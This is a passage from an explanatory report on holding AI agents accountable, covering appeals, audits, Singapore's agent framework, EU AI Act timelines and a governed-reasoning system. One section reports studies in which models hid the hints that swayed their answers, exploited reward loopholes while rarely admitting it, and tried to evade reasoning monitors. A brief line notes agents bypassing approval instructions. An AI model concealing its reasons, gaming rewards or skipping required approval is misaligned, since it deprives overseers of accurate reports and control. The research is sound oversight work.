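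Even accurate entries describe each decision but don't link to the content or the user. Researchers can therefore count and time removals, but cannot judge whether any particular removal was right.

Outside scrutiny has so far improved the format of platforms' records more than their accuracy. Earlier researchers complained that platforms reported in incompatible formats, and the Commission responded with a common template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that the template lets people check the reports against the database at scale. Trujillo and colleagues did this and found that many of the old problems remained. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission met the platforms on December 2, 2026 to discuss the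 inconsistencies, and participants said they were committed to publishing the most accurate data possible.

### An agent's explanation as evidence

When a customer asks why an AI agent closed her account, the retailer's easiest response is to send the agent's own explanation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output. An explanation can be sensible and factually correct without being faithful.

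In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 internally. One set of pathways estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. Models learn from human writing how people explain sums, which is a different skill from reporting their own calculations.

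Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which could make a better record than an explanation given afterwards. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards through a loophole. It learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

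A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so these tests may show written reasoning at its least reliable. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding their intentions when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a complicated plan than of the reason for a simple decision, such as refusing an $8 refund. It is also becoming less reliable, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and have more control over what they write.

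A reviewer can still use an explanation as a list of claims to check. If the agent's stated reason is that two parcels never arrived, the courier's receipts can disprove it, however the model reached its decision. Finding out whether the missing parcels led to the closure takes an experiment. The retailer could change the scan records in the file to show that both parcels had arrived, then run the same version of the agent on it 50 times. If the agent still closed the account 45 times, something else in the file was probably responsible, and the letter of reasons was misleading. The retailer can run this test only if it has kept the inputs and its vendor has not retired the model.

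### What operators would have to publish

Complaint totals cannot settle the dispute because they cover only the people who complained. An operator would also have to check a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged. Suppose the retailer's agent closes 600 accounts in 30 days. Thirty customers object and 24 of them win, a success rate of 80%. An outside reviewer then examines 100 of the other 570 closures and finds six mistakes, which suggests about 34 among all 570. Adding the 24 successful objections gives about 58 wrongful closures, or just under 10% of the total. The margin of error is wide, roughly 6% to 16%, but even 16% is far below 80%. On this estimate, more than half of the people with good grounds to complain had not done so.

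For each kind of decision, operators would need to publish:

- how many decisions the AI system made alone, and how many a person changed before they took effect;
- how many people received a notice, objected and won, and how long they waited;
- whether each reversal followed from new evidence, a missing document or a mistake the operator could have caught at the time;
- the error rate in a random sample of unchallenged decisions, as measured by someone outside the operator;
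- how many winners actually got their money, account or treatment back;
- how many similar cases the operator looked for and corrected after a reversal, and whether the same fault returned.

The last of these matters most to the disagreement, because a low complaint rate is less worrying when reversals also help people who did not complain. If the same fault kept leading to successful appeals, as the nursing-home owner describes, the critics would be right that the organisation was only correcting its mistakes one at a time.

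To find out whether records help, operators could report how often someone outside the engineering team opened them and what changed as a result. Shi and DiFranzo recommend distinguishing between controls that an organisation has documented, controls that researchers have observed in use, and controls that change an outcome. When the retailer first adds delivery scans to its closure notices, it could test whether they change outcomes by sending the new notice to a random half of the customers whose accounts it closes and the old notice to the rest. If 30 of 300 customers with the new notice got their accounts back, compared with 15 of 300 with the old one, the scans would probably have helped people to prove mistakes that would otherwise have stood.

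Some of this reporting has begun. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes new figures on the precision of its enforcement, although Meta assesses that precision itself. The US government is testing the collection of Medicare Advantage data by plan and type of service, and KFF reports that the government expects to require all plans to submit these data in 2027. If it also asked insurers to state whether AI had recommended each refusal, researchers could compare the refusals AI recommended with the rest.

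## How the proposals compare on one failure, and how they combine

The retailer's agent closed account 4417 on a Monday because a broken warehouse scanner made it look as if two returned parcels had never arrived. The customer objected on Wednesday, and a reviewer reopened the account on Friday. Each of the five proposals would have affected this case differently.

| Proposal | When it acts | Who has to act | Effect on account 4417 | Main cost | What it leaves undone |
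|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action limits | Before the closure | A manager writes the rule and software enforces it | The cap of 20 closures a day changes nothing; a rule requiring the courier's record keeps the account open | Connecting the courier's data; some abusive accounts stay open longer | Mistakes that no rule anticipates |
| Feedback duty | After the closure | The customer objects and a reviewer answers | The account reopens after four days | 30 minutes per objection | Mistakes that nobody reports |
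| Auditable delegation | Records the closure as it happens, for later use | Software keeps the record and an investigator reads it | Prevents nothing, but shows that Maria Ortiz's grant allowed the closure and which scanner it relied on | Engineering, storage and loss of privacy | Any correction, unless someone reads the record and acts |
| Human approval | Before the closure | An employee examines the case | The account stays open if she looks beyond the warehouse's data | 12 minutes per closure, or four hours a day | Mistakes she overlooks |
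| Liability and outside audit | Claims come afterwards; audits follow a schedule | The customer sues, or an auditor inspects | Perhaps $60 in damages; an audit might have led the retailer to check its scanners | Legal and audit fees | Losses too small to sue over |

Only an action limit or human approval could have directly stopped the closure, and both would have needed the courier's record. If a policy engine had required the warehouse to attest that the parcels were missing, the warehouse would have done so in good faith. An employee who saw the same data would probably have approved the closure. The retailer therefore has to decide what evidence a closure requires before deciding whether software or a person should check it. Software can apply the rule to every closure at little cost, but a person is more useful when the records disagree, for example if the courier has a receipt for a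 parcel that weighed much less than the goods.

Approval also takes more work than appeals for each mistake prevented or corrected. In the earlier example of 600 closures in 30 days, about 58 were wrongful. Approving all 600 beforehand would take 120 hours. If the approvers caught 80% of the mistakes, they would prevent about 46 wrongful closures, at 2.6 hours each. If they caught only 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's test of coding approvals, they would prevent about eight, at 15 hours each. Reviewing the 30 objections takes 15 hours and corrects 24 closures, at less than 40 minutes each. Appeals take the retailer less time largely because customers find the mistakes for it, but they do so only after losing their accounts.

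Liability would have been a weak incentive in this case. Even if all twelve customers affected by the scanner fault had sued and won $60 each, the retailer would have paid $720, far less than the $5,000 a year it would cost to check the scanners.

### What each mechanism needs from the others

A reviewer can correct a closure properly only if she can find the evidence behind it. If the retailer had kept only the agent's written explanation, she would have had nothing to compare with the customer's receipts except an unsupported claim about missing parcels. She might have reopened the account, but she could not have traced the mistake to the scanner or found the other eleven closures.

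Records are of little use until someone with the power to act reads them. IMDA acknowledges that agents act so fast and produce such large logs that organisations struggle to learn from them. It recommends setting alert thresholds and deciding in advance how to respond to each alert, from a scheduled review for a minor anomaly to halting the agent for a serious one. This works if the organisation wants to find problems, but the retailer loses little from a wrongful closure, so its closure records also need an outside reader, such as the ombudsman who hears further appeals.

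Someone needs to revise limits as circumstances change. IMDA advises organisations to define which events trigger a review, such as a new model, a change in the business, worse performance or a new legal requirement. Rewording a prompt might need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full one. IMDA does not list successful appeals, although they are among the clearest signs that a rule is wrong. If the retailer moved its returns to another warehouse, someone should ask whether missing scans there are good enough grounds for closing an account.

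Liability depends on connecting an action to someone who can pay. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity, linking it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and recording whether it acted independently or for a particular person. Linking an agent only to another agent leaves open who is responsible, so the retailer should ensure that every chain of agents leads to a person or department.

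A requirement for human approval needs an action limit to enforce it. IMDA discusses OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat apps such as Telegram. IMDA advises organisations to build the approval requirement into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or lose track of an instruction to ask first.

### Where the mechanisms conflict

Complete records conflict with privacy. IMDA recommends that organisations ensure nobody can delete the record of an agent's failure, but it also warns that agents that share memory and intermediate results are more likely to log sensitive data by accident. An organisation that followed the recommendation literally could be unable to delete that data. In the EU, it might also break data protection law, which the 2026 amendment to the AI Act left in force.

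Keeping sensitive data away from the agent can reduce the conflict. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells privacy technology. The agent sees only reference codes for employees, and their salaries and bank details stay inside a protected area of the hardware. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that lists the records the agent may use and the maximum it may transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits and logs the attempt. This suits payroll because the agent can start a payment without seeing the salary. A refund agent has to see a customer's orders to judge a claim, so the retailer could hide her name and address but not the facts of her case.

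Strict limits can make an agent less useful. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority be non-transferable by default. Under that default, the refund agent could not pass a narrower permission to the fraud agent, and Maria would have to authorise each agent herself. She would have more control but would need to know in advance which agents the work required.

An organisation can also start with strict limits and loosen them in stages. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025 for its own employees only. The agents could work only on low-risk systems and could not connect to external tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections. GovTech built central logging and a list of approved connections before it began extending the agents to other agencies. It also let agents run some commands in sandboxes without approval, so its staff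 had fewer requests to review.

Approval and appeals compete for the same staff. An employee who approved a closure should not judge the customer's objection to it, so a small firm that wants both needs at least two people who understand the cases.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 as guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. In MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry presented it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Version 1.5, which IMDA published in May and updated in June, takes account of comments from more than 60 companies. It has four dimensions:

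1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** Organisations choose suitable tasks, restrict the agent's tools and data, and give it an identity.
2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** They divide responsibilities between teams and suppliers, and require approval for significant actions.
3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** They test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor it.
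4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** They tell users what the agent can do and train employees who work with it.

IMDA prefers structural controls to prompt-level ones, especially for riskier actions. To stop an agent from using a tool, the organisation should block access to it rather than tell the agent not to use it. If the agent has to follow a procedure, developers should build the sequence into the software. IMDA adds that prompts vary between users, while an organisation can apply a system-level control consistently.

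Structural controls do not suit every risk. In a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that filled in social assistance applications often included irrelevant personal details. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes treated all the information it received as required. A fixed rule cannot easily determine which details matter to a particular application, so IMDA suggests giving the agent more specific instructions. It recommends additional monitoring or human review for less reliable limits.

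IMDA proposes that organisations keep human oversight effective by tracking override rates and review times, and by comparing reviewers to find those whose decisions differ sharply from the rest. It also wants reviewers to have expertise in the subject, and employees to keep practising the skills that agents are taking over. Without that practice, an organisation that switched off a faulty agent might have nobody who could do the work by hand.

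The most detailed example of combining these measures comes from Dayos, a software company that replaced its internal IT help desk system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. People handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes, without the agent. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates. It also treats requests for access as fully reversible, although someone may already have read the material by the time their access is withdrawn.

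The framework does much less for people outside the organisation. IMDA recommends telling users that they are dealing with an agent, what it is allowed to do and how the organisation uses their data. It also recommends giving them a human contact in case the agent malfunctions or they are "dissatisfied with a decision". IMDA sets no deadline for an answer and does not ask for reasons, an independent review or a correction. A relative whose account the agent closed because of a shared address might not count as a user. IMDA also suggests asking users to double-check the agent's information, which could shift the risk of a mistake like Air Canada's onto the customer.

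The framework also creates no forum. IMDA says organisations remain accountable for their agents, but a retailer would not break any rule by ignoring all of the framework's recommendations.

### The AI Act as a package

The EU's AI Act is binding and combines more of the mechanisms. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management, logs and human oversight, and it gives affected people a right to an explanation. It also provides a forum, because national authorities can investigate and fine companies. However, the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains how the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, changed the dates.

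| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Definitions, the first banned practices and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, and penalties |
| August 2, 2026 | The Act in general, including most transparency duties |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 |
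| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and education |
| August 2, 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products |

Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advises companies to keep preparing for the postponed duties and notes that the transparency requirements in Article 50 took effect on August 2. These require providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This would cover a chatbot on the retailer's website but not require the retailer to tell a customer that an agent had closed her account.

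The European Union said it postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards that companies need and the national authorities were both late. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025, but nearly a year later the Future of Privacy Forum could name only five countries that had formally notified the Commission of their contact points, with three more awaiting final national decisions. If the duties had applied on time, many companies would have had to keep records before their country had an authority ready to inspect them.

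An exemption for older systems could weaken the package for longer than the delay. If a vendor sells the first copy of a recruitment agent in November 2027, it can still sell the same type and model in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying AI model would count as such a change, so vendors may keep an outdated AI model to avoid the risk of triggering the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

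The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act takes effect on August 2, 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An employer could therefore tell a rejected applicant that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, and a court may have to decide whether that is correct.

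The Omnibus also strengthened one forum, the European Commission's AI Office. The Office can inspect the premises of the companies it supervises, order them to preserve documents, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover. It supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, with some exceptions. A retailer that rents an agent from such a company would remain under its own national authority.

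Singapore's framework covers ordinary refund agents, which the AI Act's high-risk rules leave out, but only as advice.

### Cognitive Core

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes Cognitive Core, a program for institutional decisions such as permit reviews and insurance appeals. It builds limits, human approval and records into the decision process. An AI model works through nine kinds of step, including retrieving evidence, checking it against rules and challenging a draft decision. The software enforces some of the order, so the model cannot skip the challenge after writing up a decision. The software also records every step in a hash-chained log. When the model chooses its next step, the software logs the choice and the reason before the step runs.

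Each decision ends up in one of four tiers:

- **Auto:** The decision takes effect.
- **Spot check:** The decision takes effect, and people review a 10% sample of such decisions.
- **Gate:** The decision waits until a person approves it.
- **Hold:** The decision waits at the highest level of escalation. In Seck's test, an appeal with coercive wording went into this tier.

An AI model assigns the tier using signals that the software calculates from the evidence, so whether a person sees a case depends partly on the model's judgement. The retailer could avoid this by making "gate" the default for account closures, because the model can raise a case's tier above the default but not lower it below.

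Seck tested Cognitive Core on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. He compared it with two standard ways of prompting a model: ReAct, which he ran as a single prompt, and Plan-and-Solve, which has the model write a plan and then follow it. All three had the same case files and rules. Seck's totals do not match his case-by-case results, which show one fewer correct decision for each system.

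| System | Correct, by Seck's totals | Correct, case by case | Wrong decisions held for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Core | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 2 of 2 |
| ReAct | 6 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0 of 6 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 7 |

Seck considers the last column the most important, because an institution can correct an error that it catches before the decision takes effect. But Cognitive Core held seven of the 11 cases for a person, and picking seven at random would have caught both errors 38% of the time. The prompts for the other two systems offered four possible decisions, none of which was to refer the case to a person, so the comparison favoured Cognitive Core. No human reviewers took part, so the test cannot show whether a reviewer would have noticed the two errors.

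Seck also chose the cases to expose weaknesses that Cognitive Core was designed to address, and he accepts that 11 cases are too few for reliable accuracy figures. The test still offers some support for checking a decision in separate steps. In one case, the model using Plan-and-Solve correctly found in its plan that the patient did not meet the insurer's criteria, but still overturned the refusal.

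The extra steps can also do harm. One patient had requested surgery on two levels of the spine, but the evidence supported only one. Cognitive Core's first draft correctly approved one level. After the challenge step criticised the draft, the model changed its decision and approved both. A second challenge did not resolve the case, so it went to a human reviewer. The reviewer would have received the wrong decision instead of the correct draft, although the log would have contained both.

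In the runs Seck timed, Cognitive Core took five to 11 minutes per case, compared with 12 to 83 seconds for the other systems. At five minutes each, the retailer's 20 daily closures would take 100 minutes of processing, but its 2,000 refund claims would take 167 hours. The retailer could process many claims at once, but the expense would be hard to justify for an $8 refund.

Cognitive Core might still have closed account 4417. It measures how complete the evidence is by dividing the number of sources that returned data by the number the organisation told it to consult. If the retailer had listed only the warehouse, the score would have been 100%, even though the courier's receipts would have shown that the customer returned both parcels.
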